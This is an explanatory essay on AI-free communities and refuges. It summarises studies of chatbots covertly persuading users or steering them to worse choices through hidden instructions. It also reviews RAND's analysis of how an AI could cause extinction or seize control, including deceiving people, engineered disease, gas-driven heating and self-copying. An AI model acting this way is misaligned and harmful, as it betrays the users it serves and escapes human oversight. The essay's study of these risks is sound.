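Slow, hidden influence seems to be much weaker. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot for everyday use. After four weeks, some of the chatbots began to argue quietly against their users' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the subject came up naturally. Other people used a normal chatbot for the same eight weeks, then had one conversation in which an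 AI openly tried to change their minds.

Eight weeks of hidden argument shifted support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation. The 1-point shift is too small to distinguish from zero, although the researchers did find a slight effect on a more sensitive three-question scale. They measured the 21-point shift immediately after the conversation, so the gap would probably narrow with time.

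Part of the difference arose because the chatbot had few opportunities to make its argument. It brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was meant to influence never saw the argument, even though the researchers had added features to encourage talk about the economy. But people who saw it more often did not change their views more, so passing remarks also seem to be a weak form of persuasion. Users also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

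A group that uses AI only now and then therefore faces little risk from hidden arguments about subjects it never raises. Long, open conversations are a greater risk, though a group that never uses AI avoids both risks. A rule against such conversations would do more good than a rule against occasional use.

Asking an AI for practical advice is more dangerous than hearing its passing remarks, because the person asking has already raised the subject. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 233 people consulted an AI adviser about ordinary decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a friend. Some advisers had a hidden instruction to promote a worse option. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) reports that those advisers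 multiplied the odds of preferring a worse option by five to eight, and that over three quarters of their users still called them helpful. A settlement that consults AI only about which pump to buy could still be steered towards a worse pump.

The damage may be reversible if someone finds out in time. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* that AI could talk people into conspiracy theories, but that later corrections undid the effect. A group could therefore ask members to report any conversation with an AI and discuss it together. Labels are a poor substitute. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment in which most people believed a label saying that AI had written a message, but the message persuaded them just as much.

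Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that there is no evidence of strong AI persuasion outside studies, even though every political campaign can now use it. This is more reassuring for elections than for a shelter, because an AI system would need to persuade only one person with a key to get in.

### Whether a group that refuses AI can compete

A group that refuses AI may lose out to groups that use it, even if nobody persuades its members to accept it. Its businesses earn less, its defences fall behind, and its young people leave for better-paid work. Each loss makes the others worse, until the group adopts AI or dwindles away.

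Nolt reports that after the 2009 recession, a growing number of Amish business owners said they could not keep customers without phones. A district's rule stops its members from using a forbidden device to undercut one another, but it does not bind competitors outside the district.

Suppose a workshop makes a table for $900 and sells it for $1,000. Rivals then use AI to cut their costs, and the market price falls to $880. The workshop now loses $20 on every table. The argument from competition has three common replies, and each would help this workshop in a different way.

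Legal protection keeps people who refuse AI from losing access to essential services. A right to offline services would let the carpenter visit a bank and file taxes on paper, but it would not help the carpenter sell tables. A law banning AI throughout the trade would help with sales, but only if it also covered imports.

A **subsidy** would cover the loss directly. The workshop needs $20 a table to break even and $120 to earn what it did before. Taxpayers would have to keep paying, and the bill would grow as AI got cheaper. Zurich's authorities raised a similar objection to offline services.

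Some goods are valuable because people made them. If buyers will pay 14% more for a table that a person designed and built, the workshop can charge about $1,003 and is back where it started. This works for furniture, live music and handwritten letters, but much less well for wheat, since few people care who planned the harvest. The premium also disappears if buyers suspect the maker secretly uses AI.

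The Amish are evidence that a group can refuse technology without being ruined. They had rejected cars and mains electricity for generations and still numbered over 300,000 in 2015. But they refuse selectively, and Nolt's examples include an inventor with patents and a workshop full of modern machinery. A group that refused every product made with the help of AI would have a much harder time.

An AI-free zone is much easier to maintain inside a country than as a country, and security is the strongest reason. A community can rely on the police and courts of the country around it, which may use AI on its behalf, but a country has no such protector. Front Porch Republic's essay mocks the claim that "If we don't build it, they will", but the claim is a serious one between armed states, because one state cannot sue another for using AI.

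### Finding out that AI has got in

A group can enforce a rule only if it notices when someone breaks it. AI could come in through a member, a supplier or a device.

Amish church members can hide a phone far more easily than a car. In 2014 an Amish businessman spoke to young people in Lancaster about the dangers of internet phones. Many of them already had one, and so did many of their parents. He argued that the community can no longer judge people's choices when a private device hides them.

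Inspections can take years to find a hidden phone. If one of a community's 20 households has one and the elders search five homes at random before each twice-yearly review, each round has a 25% chance of including the right home. The chance rises to only 68% after two years, and even then the elders may miss a phone that someone is carrying. Allowing only bulky, shared equipment, as some Amish districts do, makes breaches visible without searches. Letting members confess without being expelled also helps, because a group that punishes every lapse severely will hear about fewer of them.

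A supplier's use of AI is harder to see. A vet may check a diagnosis with a chatbot, and a seed merchant may let one write the planting advice. The group can ban this in its contracts, but it can't easily check, because the advice looks the same either way. It also has to decide how far up the supply chain its rule applies. The Amish usually decide by ownership and control. A firm in which outsiders hold 51% need not follow the Ordnung, even if the other partner is Amish. A group worried about manipulation would do better to consider whether a supplier's advice could lead to something the group can't undo. It could then ask for a second opinion before digging a new well, but not before buying a bag of seed.

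Chatbots themselves are easier to check. Velez and colleagues point out that hidden persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so auditors can send it the same questions repeatedly and look for changes in its answers. A group that refuses AI would have to trust outsiders to run these checks.

Devices can change after a group has approved them. When Amish builders began to use mobile phones, the phones had no internet access. An update can now add an AI assistant to a tractor or a printer. A limited connection can also let AI in. Nolt mentions an Amish-owned company that builds computers with e-mail but no web access, and an AI system can write e-mails. Even a computer with no connection may contain a small AI model. A rule that names forbidden products will soon be out of date, so a group would do better to refuse any device whose maker can change what it does after the sale.

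## Setting up a place that runs without modern technology

A group can refuse everything that runs a program or receives a signal, rather than judging devices one at a time. An AI system then has nothing in the settlement to run on, and no screen or speaker through which to talk to anyone there. Greater intelligence doesn't help it, because even a superintelligence needs a computer to run on.

An AI cannot reach a place that runs without modern technology over a network, and its attempts at persuasion can arrive only as fast as visitors and letters do. Machines can still walk or fly in. The people inside must also grow food, give birth and mend their tools without much of the technology that keeps people alive elsewhere.

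### Proposals for a world without AI

The online essay *When fooming, uphold the option to live in an AGI-free world* argues in detail for a world closed to AI. "Fooming" is slang for an AI improving itself so quickly that it leaves people far behind. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do almost any mental task a person can. The essay argues that anyone who sets off this rapid self-improvement should make sure every person alive can choose to live without AGI.

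The proposed refuge is a whole galaxy. An AI would enforce a ban on AGI there forever and do nothing else. Nothing outside could affect the galaxy, and its inhabitants probably could not see what happened elsewhere. People who chose to live there would wake up on a planet as much like Earth before AGI as possible. If they later built a tyranny or killed themselves with a plague, nobody would step in. A milder version would ban AI for only 100 or 1,000 years.

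The essay estimates that roughly ten galaxies are within reach for every living person, and it would count self-improving AI as a massive failure if anyone got less than a thousandth of an equal share. That minimum is a hundredth of a galaxy, so 100 people could pool their minimum shares and have a galaxy to themselves. Anyone who expects self-improving AI to go well should therefore expect there to be enough resources for a place that runs without modern technology.

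The option would also make the future at least fairly good, since human life could continue there whatever happened elsewhere. It rules out replacing living people with other beings, however clever or happy. But its main purpose is to make developers picture concretely what an AI would have to do, which is to protect something fragile for trillions of years. Good behaviour in familiar situations is poor evidence that an AI could do this.

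The essay concedes that people who start such a process won't get this result even if they try, and that a process good enough to deliver it would probably offer something better. It puts the chance that everyone gets such a share below 1% and advises against starting the process, so the proposal is more useful as a test of other people's optimism than as a plan.

It also requires advanced technology. The enforcing AI would probably have to stay ahead of the inhabitants forever, so their safety would depend on one machine already inside. *Surrendering with dignity*, a joke on the Effective Altruism Forum, has a similar weakness on a smaller scale. It offers AI the universe in exchange for Iceland, which people would keep as long as the AI honoured the deal.

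In *Shutting down AI is not enough. We need to destroy all technology*, Barnett (2023) parodied calls for a worldwide halt to large AI training runs by demanding the destruction of everything down to hand axes, since any exception might let civilisation return and build AI again. That concern is reasonable for a permanent ban across a whole planet. A refuge only has to exclude things that could carry an AI or its messages today, so it can keep steel axes, spectacles, bicycles and printed books.

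### What refuge planners were preparing for

Most of the practical figures come from people planning for war, plague and famine. The economist Hanson (2007), in *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction*, asked how a few survivors could rebuild after a disaster caused society to collapse. Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra (2015), in *Isolated Refuges for Surviving Global Catastrophes*, proposed complete isolation from the Earth's surface as the highest standard for a refuge. Turchin and Green, in *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, compared 15 islands and island groups.

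Beckstead (2015), in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, was more sceptical. Jehn and colleagues (2026), in *No Place to Hide?*, reviewed 152 documents on which societies would cope best with global disasters and concluded that nowhere on Earth is a complete refuge.

| Source | Disasters considered | Bearing on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson | Wars, plagues, earthquakes and the social collapse that follows | AI is not among the disasters he models |
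| Baum and colleagues | A wide range of global catastrophes | Their design qualities are general, with none specific to AI |
| Beckstead | 14 kinds, from asteroids to runaway AI | A runaway AI would probably destroy any survivors |
| Turchin and Green | Natural disasters, wars, pandemics, rogue weapons | Remote islands might escape some AI threats |
| Jehn and colleagues | Nuclear war, asteroids, volcanoes, cyberattacks, solar storms, pandemics | Cyberattacks are the nearest case |

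Beckstead describes building a refuge as a bet that a catastrophe will happen, that the people in the refuge will survive it, and that they will be able to help civilisation recover in a way that other survivors could not. He thinks people in a refuge would not survive runaway AI.

Turchin and Green are less sure, but their clearest example involves a much weaker opponent. They imagine a large army of military drones that starts attacking people indiscriminately because of a wrong command or a computer virus. Families on an island without robots might go unnoticed until the drones ran out of batteries, fuel or ammunition, so this is one of the few AI disasters that a refuge could survive without being rescued.

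### How many people

Hanson assumes humanity needs at least 100 survivors living close together. He points to estimates that groups of about 70 people first settled Polynesia and the Americas. Turchin and Green recommend an island population of 100 to 1,000, and cite ecological studies for minimum populations of 50 in the short term and 500 in the long term.

Inbreeding explains why the two minimums differ so much. In a closed group, the share of genetic variety lost in each generation is about

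1 / (2N)

where N is the number of people who have children, adjusted for unequal family sizes. If N is 50, the group loses 1% a generation, and after 20 generations, or about 500 years, it has lost 1 − 0.99^20, or 18%. If N is 500, it has lost only 2%. N leaves out children and the old, so a village with an N of 500 may have well over 1,000 inhabitants. The 2014 paper that Turchin and Green cite, by Frankham and colleagues, in fact argued for doubling both minimums.

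A settlement can ignore most of this if it expects to rejoin the world within a generation or if its members marry into neighbouring villages. Chance deaths are a more urgent problem for a small group. A village of 100 may have one midwife and one blacksmith, and one outbreak of fever could kill both. A larger group has people who could replace them, but Turchin and Green warn that larger groups are harder to govern and more likely to break quarantine.

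Even if people in a refuge survive, rebuilding would be slow. Hanson estimates that 100 people could return humanity to its present numbers and productivity within 20,000 years of reaching the growth rate of early farmers. His figures make this plausible. Early farming populations doubled about every 1,000 years, and growing from 10,000 people to the 6.6 billion alive when he wrote takes just over 19 doublings, or about 19,000 years.

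### Feeding 500 people

Suppose a group of 500 people, in the middle of Turchin and Green's range, grows wheat with oxen as English villagers did around 1300. Historians' estimates of English wheat yields then centre on about ten bushels an acre, or 670 kg per hectare, of which farmers had to keep about 170 kg as seed.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Food for 500 people at 2,200 kilocalories a day | 401 million kilocalories a year |
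| Wheat needed, at 3,400 kilocalories per kg | 118 tonnes |
| Usable wheat per hectare, after seed and a 10% loss to damp and mice | 450 kg |
| Land under wheat | 262 hectares |
| Ploughland, with a third resting each year | 393 hectares |

Allowing roughly 80 hectares of pasture and hayfield for the oxen and 250 hectares of woodland to heat the houses brings the total to about 720 hectares, a square 2.7 km on each side. This is closer to a minimum than a comfortable amount, because a healthy diet also needs beans, vegetables and some fat.

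The harvest is the hardest part of the work. According to a thirteenth-century English farming manual, five people could reap and bind two acres a day, or 0.16 hectares each. Cutting 262 hectares therefore takes about 1,620 days of work. If only 15 days are dry, 108 of perhaps 250 able adults have to reap at once. Wheat takes less work over the whole year than that suggests. American farmers in 1800 spent about 56 hours on an acre of wheat, which would come to 145 hours a year for each adult here. Looking after animals, cutting wood, grinding flour and making cloth would take up much of their remaining time.

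In a bad year, the food supply falls by a larger percentage than the yield, because the village still needs the same amount of seed. If the yield falls by 30%, the village must still set aside 170 kg of seed per hectare. After losses, it has about 71 tonnes to eat instead of 118, a shortfall of 40%. To cover one such year, it needs a reserve of 47 tonnes of grain, which it must store dry and replace before it spoils.

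Potatoes need much less land. Before the famine of the 1840s, Irish farmers harvested around 15 tonnes per hectare. At that yield, with a tenth kept for seed and a quarter of the rest lost to rot, about 52 hectares would feed the same 500 people. But relying on one crop is dangerous, as Ireland found when a single disease ruined its potatoes across the country. A village would be safer planting several crops that are vulnerable to different pests, though it would need more land.

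Hanson doubts that a very small group could farm. He thinks 100 survivors might have to hunt and gather until their numbers grew. Hunter-gatherers usually live at densities below one person per square kilometre, so 500 of them would need at least 500 square kilometres, about 70 times as much land as the farmers would.

The most isolated places tend to be the worst for growing food. Turchin and Green's favourite site is Kerguelen, a French archipelago in the southern Indian Ocean, which they say could support people for a long time. It is too cold for wheat and has no large trees. It has 3,000 sheep by their count. If the islanders could eat 1,000 a year without shrinking the flock, at 20 kg of meat each, that would feed only about 60 people. Any others would depend on fish, seabirds and other local food.

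Water is easier on a well-chosen site. A spring above the houses needs no pump. If the village has to lift its water 30 metres from a well, two people pumping all day can supply 15 litres for each of its 500 people.

Jehn and colleagues report that regions already using little fertiliser, fuel or machinery should keep up their food production even if infrastructure collapses, but that small farms of this kind produce less to begin with. People who already farm this way have a great advantage over those who have only read about it.

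### Medicine, tools and books

Some of the most valuable medicine needs no electronics. Settlers can keep latrines away from wells, wash their hands, boil instruments, and treat severe diarrhoea with clean water, sugar and salt. They can write these instructions on one page, although nineteenth-century doctors learned much of this slowly and after many deaths.

Antibiotics lose strength over the years, most vaccines need refrigeration, and a village of 500 can't make insulin. One or two people in a group that size may have type 1 diabetes, and they would die soon after their insulin ran out. Surgeons could still set bones and perform some operations, but many patients would die without reliable anaesthetics or blood transfusions.

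Tools last longer than medicines. If a farming village uses one or two kilograms of iron per person each year, a stock of 20 tonnes would last 500 people 20 to 40 years. One lorry could deliver it before the settlement cut itself off. A blacksmith can reforge broken tools with charcoal but can't make a ball bearing or a spectacle lens, so the village should avoid equipment that depends on such parts or store enough spares for decades.

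Hanson warns more generally that the value of any tool or skill in a refuge depends on what surrounds it. A nuclear engineer, for example, is worth millions in a rich country and nothing in a poor one. In a later version of his chapter, which Beckstead quotes, he predicts that machines in a refuge would soon break down and that many books would contain knowledge of little practical use. He suggests stocking a refuge with real hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers, along with the tools they find useful.

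Beckstead replies that most disasters short of extinction would spare many such people. He notes that over 100 largely uncontacted peoples already live without modern technology. A refuge might add the advantage of having skilled people work together in one place, with food and equipment. That seems right for a pandemic that leaves scattered survivors, but gathering everyone in one place is a disadvantage against an opponent that searches for people.

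Books still matter for knowledge that nobody uses every year, such as how to set a dislocated shoulder or build a seagoing boat. The village must keep them on paper because a memory card, though it holds more, can only be read with the kind of device the settlement excludes. Turchin and Green mention a disk of tiny engraved text and drawings, made by the Long Now Foundation, that can be read with only a microscope. They also describe how practical knowledge disappears without any disaster. Northern peoples who come to depend on rifles and motorboats can lose their older methods of survival, and a manual may not be enough to restore them.

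### Dealing with outsiders

The people setting up a refuge have to decide how much they want to know about the outside world. Baum and colleagues list secrecy, accessibility, isolation and the ability to monitor events outside among the qualities of a good refuge, but some of these conflict. A refuge that latecomers can find is harder to keep secret, and one that monitors the outside needs some channel to it, which makes the refuge less isolated.

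A simple crystal radio, which has no battery or software, can't run an AI, but it can still receive an AI's broadcasts. If a broadcast announces that the danger has passed, listeners can't tell whether it came from a government or from an AI imitating one. They could send two people to look, or wait for a particular relative to arrive in person. Both methods are slow enough to give them time to think.

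Distance itself provides some isolation. Kerguelen has no airport, and the return voyage from Réunion takes 28 days. Turchin and Green consider an airstrip a danger because aircraft bring infections quickly. They cite New Caledonia and American Samoa, where strict quarantine prevented any deaths from the 1918 influenza. Jehn and colleagues report that islands had 65 excess deaths per 100,000 people in the Covid-19 pandemic, compared with 194 elsewhere.

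Beckstead notes that isolated peoples are vulnerable to diseases that others resist, so a village that stays closed for decades may suffer badly from infections its first visitor brings. Jehn and colleagues point out that a remote society is also far from help. Residents may have to turn away desperate people, including their own relatives, and some will refuse to do so.

Total isolation also cuts off trade in salt, iron and medicine. A village could instead trade at a fixed place outside its boundary and carry in only goods it can inspect. This would keep devices out fairly well, but it wouldn't protect the traders from persuasion, so they would have to report what they heard.

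### A bunker, a village or another planet

| | Bunker | Remote farming village | Mars settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time it can last | Months to about five years on stores | Indefinitely, if harvests hold | Indefinitely only if it can make all its own parts |
| Main needs | Food stores, air, power, removal of heat | Land, animals, seed, practised farmers | Sealed buildings, made air, recycled water, spare parts |
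| Equipment an AI could use | Whatever controls the air and power | None, if the rules hold | Nearly all the life-support equipment |
| Best suited to | Short, violent disasters | Long, less violent ones | Disasters confined to Earth |

Bunkers are common, but their stores are small. Beckstead reports that Switzerland's communal bunkers have room for the whole population and food for four and a half months. One private builder sells shelters that are supposed to support 8 to 200 adults for between six months and five years, and another planned to stock a year's food. Nuclear submarines typically carry over 100 people and can stay submerged for more than 90 days. None of these was designed to hide people from an AI, and all depend on machinery.

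Storing more food is feasible. Five years of wheat for 500 people comes to 590 tonnes. Growing food underground is much harder, because lamps have to replace the sun. Five hundred people use about 53 kilowatts of food energy. If lamps and plants together turn 1% of the electricity into food energy, the bunker needs 5.3 megawatts around the clock, which requires a small power station. Nearly all that power ends up as heat, and Baum and colleagues warn that an underground refuge will overheat unless it can release heat into rock, groundwater, ice or the air above. A bunker that grows its own food therefore depends heavily on modern technology.

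Some people in the AI industry apparently want a retreat. SurvivalBlog quotes James Barrat, author of a book on the dangers of AI, as saying that an alarming number of highly placed people in the field had told him about houses they could flee to. The quotation is undated and includes no names. It is evidence that some insiders are worried, but not that they have worked out how a house would protect them from an AI.

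Turchin and Green suggest using a bunker for the violent first weeks and an island for the years that follow. A village could make a bunker cheaply with a stone cellar, hand-worked bellows and a few weeks of food.

Mars appeals to people who think nowhere on Earth is far enough from AI. *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (2024) argues that if hostile AI took over one planet, people on others might survive and learn from the failure. But it also says that AI is advancing far faster than space travel and is likely to be a key tool for reaching other planets. A colony that needed AI to reach Mars would have AI from the start.

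Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of DeepMind, once discussed Mars as a refuge while at Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, but two published accounts of the conversation differ. Maureen Dowd wrote in Vanity Fair in 2017 that Musk called Mars a refuge in case AI turned on humanity, and Hassabis replied that AI would follow people there. In Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk, Musk presents Mars as insurance against war, asteroids or the collapse of civilisation, Hassabis adds AI to the list of threats, and Musk falls silent for almost a minute. Both accounts are second-hand, so the exact words are uncertain. Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, also wrote in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism* that even Mars may not be safe from a hostile superintelligence.

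What is known about the journey supports Hassabis's reply. A radio signal takes between 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars, so an AI on Earth could not steer a machine there in real time. But an AI that had copied itself to the colony's computers would face no such delay. The colonists could not unplug those computers, as a waterworks can, because they would need the computers to keep their air breathable.

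Turchin and Green sensibly propose Devon Island, in the Canadian Arctic, as a place to test whether people could build a self-sustaining settlement on Mars. Researchers already simulate life on Mars at a small station on the island's cold, dry plateau, but the station is seasonal and cannot grow its own food. If people can't build a self-sustaining settlement there, with breathable air and a village 165 km away, they can't build one on Mars.

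### What a satellite can see

A farm that feeds 500 people is almost impossible to hide from above. Companies sell satellite pictures in which each pixel covers a square of ground about 30 cm across, which is enough detail to make out a cart or a haystack. The company Planet photographs nearly all the Earth's land every day at three to four metres per pixel. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites pass over the same place about every five days, and anyone can download their pictures free at ten metres per pixel.

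In a satellite image with ten-metre pixels, the village's 393 hectares of ploughland fill about 39,000 pixels. The fields turn from brown to green to gold on a regular schedule, which crop-mapping software uses to identify wheat. Cloud hides the ground from ordinary cameras, but radar satellites can image the ground through it, day or night. Researchers have used satellite images to measure the houses and gardens of isolated villages in the Amazon and estimate how many people live there.

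Heat is harder to detect, at least with older satellites. Fire-watching satellites pass several times a day, but their pixels are 375 metres wide, so they will detect burning stubble but probably miss a cooking fire under a roof. Landsat measures heat in pixels about 100 metres wide. If 100 homes spread over four hectares each burn five kilowatts of wood, the average is 12.5 watts per square metre, which warms the surface by perhaps one degree. A sharper camera can pick out individual roofs. If each home's heat escapes through a 60-square-metre roof, the roof gives off about 83 watts per square metre and stands out on a cold night. In 2023 the British company SatVu put a heat camera with a resolution of 3.5 metres into orbit, although the satellite failed within months.

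Smoke reveals a village at closer range, especially to a drone on a still morning. Dry wood and a long flue reduce the smoke. Gardens under trees are harder to spot than open fields, but they yield less food, so the same number of people need more land. A bunker has only doors and vents on the surface, but warm air from the vents may melt the snow around them.

Camouflage also can't hide a place that already appears in old pictures. Archives of daily images go back years, and an AI system with a copy could search them for signs that someone had dug a large hole in a forest. Founders who want secrecy would have to conceal the construction itself, including the orders for concrete and 20 tonnes of iron.

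Living openly and looking ordinary is more realistic than hiding. There are hundreds of millions of small farms, many without tractors or electricity, and a refuge can't be distinguished from a poor village in satellite images. This favours joining an existing farming district over building on an empty island, where any smoke would stand out. How much this matters depends on whether an AI system would search for refuges.

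### The price for the people inside

Low-technology life is dangerous for children. Comparisons of many pre-industrial societies suggest that about a quarter of babies died in their first year and nearly half of all children died before adulthood. A village with a steady population of 500 and a life expectancy of 35 would have about 14 births a year (500 divided by 35), and six or seven of those children would die before adulthood. The same number of people in a rich country, with a life expectancy of 80, would have about six births a year and lose a child roughly once in 25 years.

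Women would carry much of the risk. If nearly half the children die, each woman needs about four births on average to keep the village from shrinking. In England before modern medicine, roughly one birth in 100 killed the mother. At that rate, a woman who gives birth four times has about a 4% chance of dying as a result.

A settlement that understands germs would do better than this, though there are no good figures for a village with modern knowledge and no modern supplies. Suppose that living there adds 15 percentage points to a child's risk of dying. The move then improves the child's own chances only if

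p × s > 0.15

where p is the chance of a catastrophe during childhood and s is the chance that the refuge would save a child whom the catastrophe would otherwise have killed. If the refuge works half the time, p has to be above 30%. A parent with a lower estimate would be making the child less safe.

The usual case for refuges rests instead on the generations that would never exist if humanity died out. Beckstead thinks refuges would cost a lot per life saved, and could look worthwhile mainly to someone who gives those generations great weight. On that view, the hardships of a village of 500 might be justified even if every child in it would have been safer elsewhere. But the children would then be bearing a risk for other people's benefit without having been asked.

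*When fooming, uphold the option to live in an AGI-free world* proposes giving each person now alive the choice to live in such a world, but it offers no similar way out to those born in the closed galaxy, who might not know that anything else exists. People born in a village on Earth could leave if the outside world survives. Amish churches, for example, baptise people only when they are old enough to decide, so someone born among them can decline. But leaving is hard for a person with little schooling. In 1972, the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to end their children's schooling after the eighth grade. Justice William Douglas dissented in part, arguing that the court should hear what the children wanted.

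Founders can avoid much of this harm by waiting until a catastrophe to impose strict isolation. Before then, there is no reason to deny a sick child antibiotics, and a clinic an hour's walk outside the boundary would save most of the children who would die under strict isolation. Baum and colleagues want a refuge to be occupied at all times, because nobody can predict when a disaster will come, but the occupants could be adult volunteers rather than families. They could serve for a year or two each, as scientists do on Kerguelen, and maintain the fields, tools and seed. If the crew includes men and women young enough to have children, they can put off raising any there until nowhere else is safer.

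## Judging whether people in hiding would survive

A refuge with good harvests, tools and quarantine can still fail if a hostile AI hunts for it, or if the AI's industry makes the land unliveable. No AI has ever tried either, so the debate depends on calculations of how hard people are to kill and guesses about what an AI would gain by killing the last of them.

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes two fears among experts, that people will use extremely powerful AI as a weapon and that they will lose control of it. Hiding is more promising against a human attacker, who also needs a habitable planet and will eventually die, than against an AI beyond human control, which may have neither limitation.

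### Why killing everyone is hard

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 forecasters estimated the risks of global disasters and tried to change one another's minds. In the tournament, "extinction" meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left.

Many forecasters thought it would be extremely hard for an AI to reduce the human population to about 5,000. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, quotes a team that pointed to the two million people living in the Sahara and the roughly 10,000 in uncontacted tribes. With 8.2 billion people alive, an AI would have to kill all but one in every 1.6 million.

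Other teams doubted that an AI would try to hunt down people in hiding. One compared people in remote places to raccoons, which an AI would have no reason to exterminate because they hardly threaten it. Another thought that even an AI obsessed with a single goal would be unlikely to search every jungle village.

Remoteness helps people survive even an AI that wants everyone dead, but being harmless helps only if the AI kills for practical reasons and its other activities leave people somewhere to live.

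*Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, also finds it unclear whether nuclear war or a pandemic could kill everyone. It concludes with much more confidence that natural disasters won't, because the data on those is better.

### RAND's extinction report

The most detailed attempt to test the argument is the RAND Corporation's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025. Its lead author was Michael Vermeer, who also wrote RAND's study of how governments might fight a rogue AI. He describes the project in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

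Vermeer worked with an engineer and a mathematician to try to disprove their own hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They asked only whether an AI could cause human extinction, not whether it would try, and they did not count the collapse of society as extinction.

| Means of attack | RAND's conclusion | What could keep some people alive |
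|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | No plausible way to cause extinction | Too few warheads to hit everyone or contaminate all farmland |
| Engineered diseases | Cannot rule out extinction | Communities that isolate themselves in time |
| Heating the planet with industrial gases | A true extinction threat | Stopping the attack before it is complete |

The nuclear finding assumes that the AI can launch all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads. Even if it aimed them at the places with the most to burn, the fires would produce less ash than the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs.

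A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. But those survivors would be spread thinly. If the disease reached a village of 500, the expected number of survivors would be 0.05, so the village would almost certainly die out. A refuge therefore has to keep the disease out altogether.

Vermeer's team thought that a combination of diseases could probably kill nearly everyone it reached. The main obstacle to extinction would be communities that shut themselves off, which the AI would have to infect or kill by other means. This is the report's best support for refuges, because it means isolation is what would most likely prevent extinction.

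Isolation would not protect people from extreme global heating. Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. Releasing a few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the world's annual plastic production, could make everywhere on Earth too hot to live in. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the RAND report's reservation that it is "unclear how AI might be instrumental" in this. An AI would have to arrange production on that scale without anyone understanding what it was for.

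The team concluded that an AI would need all of the following to cause extinction:

- the goal of killing everyone
- control of key physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to keep running without people to maintain it
- the ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they help it and don't notice what it is doing

Disconnected equipment makes the second harder to get, and rules against talking to AI weaken the fourth. A refuge does not affect the first or the third.

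AI still needs people to maintain the power stations and data centres it depends on, which protects everyone for now. As the report notes, these would almost certainly shut down if an attack killed enough people. However, a capable AI could wait until robots can do the work. A separate RAND paper warns that millions of robots may one day be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI.

The report also considers combined attacks. A disease might not have to kill more than 99% of people if nuclear weapons then hit the places where survivors had gathered. The few left would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. Small, scattered settlements are better protected against the weapons but less able to recover from a bad harvest.

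The method's main weakness is that it covers only three kinds of attack, all already known. One team in the tournament argued that an advanced AI could develop technologies nobody has thought of yet. RAND's findings are therefore reasonable evidence about an AI of roughly human skill, but much weaker evidence about a superintelligence.

### What the forecasts imply about survivors

Forecasters in the tournament gave separate estimates for catastrophe, in which more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years, and for extinction. Comparing the two gives a rough idea of how often they expected a catastrophe to leave survivors. "Superforecasters" are people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly about politics and economics over short periods.

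| Risk by 2100, and who estimated it | Catastrophe | Extinction | Extinction divided by catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI (AI experts) | 12% | 3% | 25% |
| AI (superforecasters) | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| Nuclear weapons (superforecasters) | 4% | 0.074% | 2% |

The last column is approximate because it divides one median by another, but it suggests that both groups expected most AI catastrophes to leave more than 5,000 people alive. It also suggests that superforecasters thought an AI catastrophe was about ten times as likely as a nuclear one to end in extinction. *The Extinction Tournament*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, says this may be because an AI can hunt down survivors.

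Forecasters made their last changes in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, and their forecasts of AI progress have since proved poor. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* looked at four measures of AI progress and found that superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of only 9.7%, while experts had given them 24.6%. The institute also found no relationship between people's accuracy on short-range questions and their views about long-range risks, so the experts' better record on AI doesn't show that they are right about extinction.

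Estimates of such small probabilities also depend on how the question is asked. A reader commenting on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* points to a survey of the public in which changing the format altered estimates of the risk by a factor of about a million. An employee of the institute replied that the size of the effect had surprised its staff.

The ratio of extinction to catastrophe may be more reliable than either estimate because it depends less on when dangerous AI arrives. But it still depends on how capable an AI the forecasters imagined, and they were underestimating AI at the time.

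### An AI in control can take its time

RAND calculated how many people an attack would kill. An AI that wants control can get it with far fewer deaths. In May 1940 German bombers killed roughly 1,000 people in Rotterdam, and the Dutch commander surrendered the same day because Germany threatened to do the same to Utrecht. The raid killed about one in 9,000 of the country's roughly nine million people.

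Once an AI is in control, it no longer has to kill everyone in a single attack. It can take centuries, use any method, and try again whenever one fails. This is consistent with the superforecasters' estimates of a 1% chance of extinction by 2100 and a 3% chance by 2200, which assume that AI able to replace human labour arrives by 2070.

A small yearly risk becomes a large one over centuries. If a hidden village has a 1% chance each year of being found and destroyed, its chance of lasting 100 years is 0.99^100, or 37%, and its chance of lasting 500 years is 0.7%. If there are 100 such villages and their risks are independent, the chance that at least one is left is 48% after 500 years and 0.4% after 1,000 years.

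This example is too pessimistic because it leaves out that surviving villages can found new ones. If they do so faster than the AI destroys them, the number of villages grows. The example also leaves out common-cause failures, which makes it too optimistic about other risks. For instance, one new kind of sensor could reveal every village at once.

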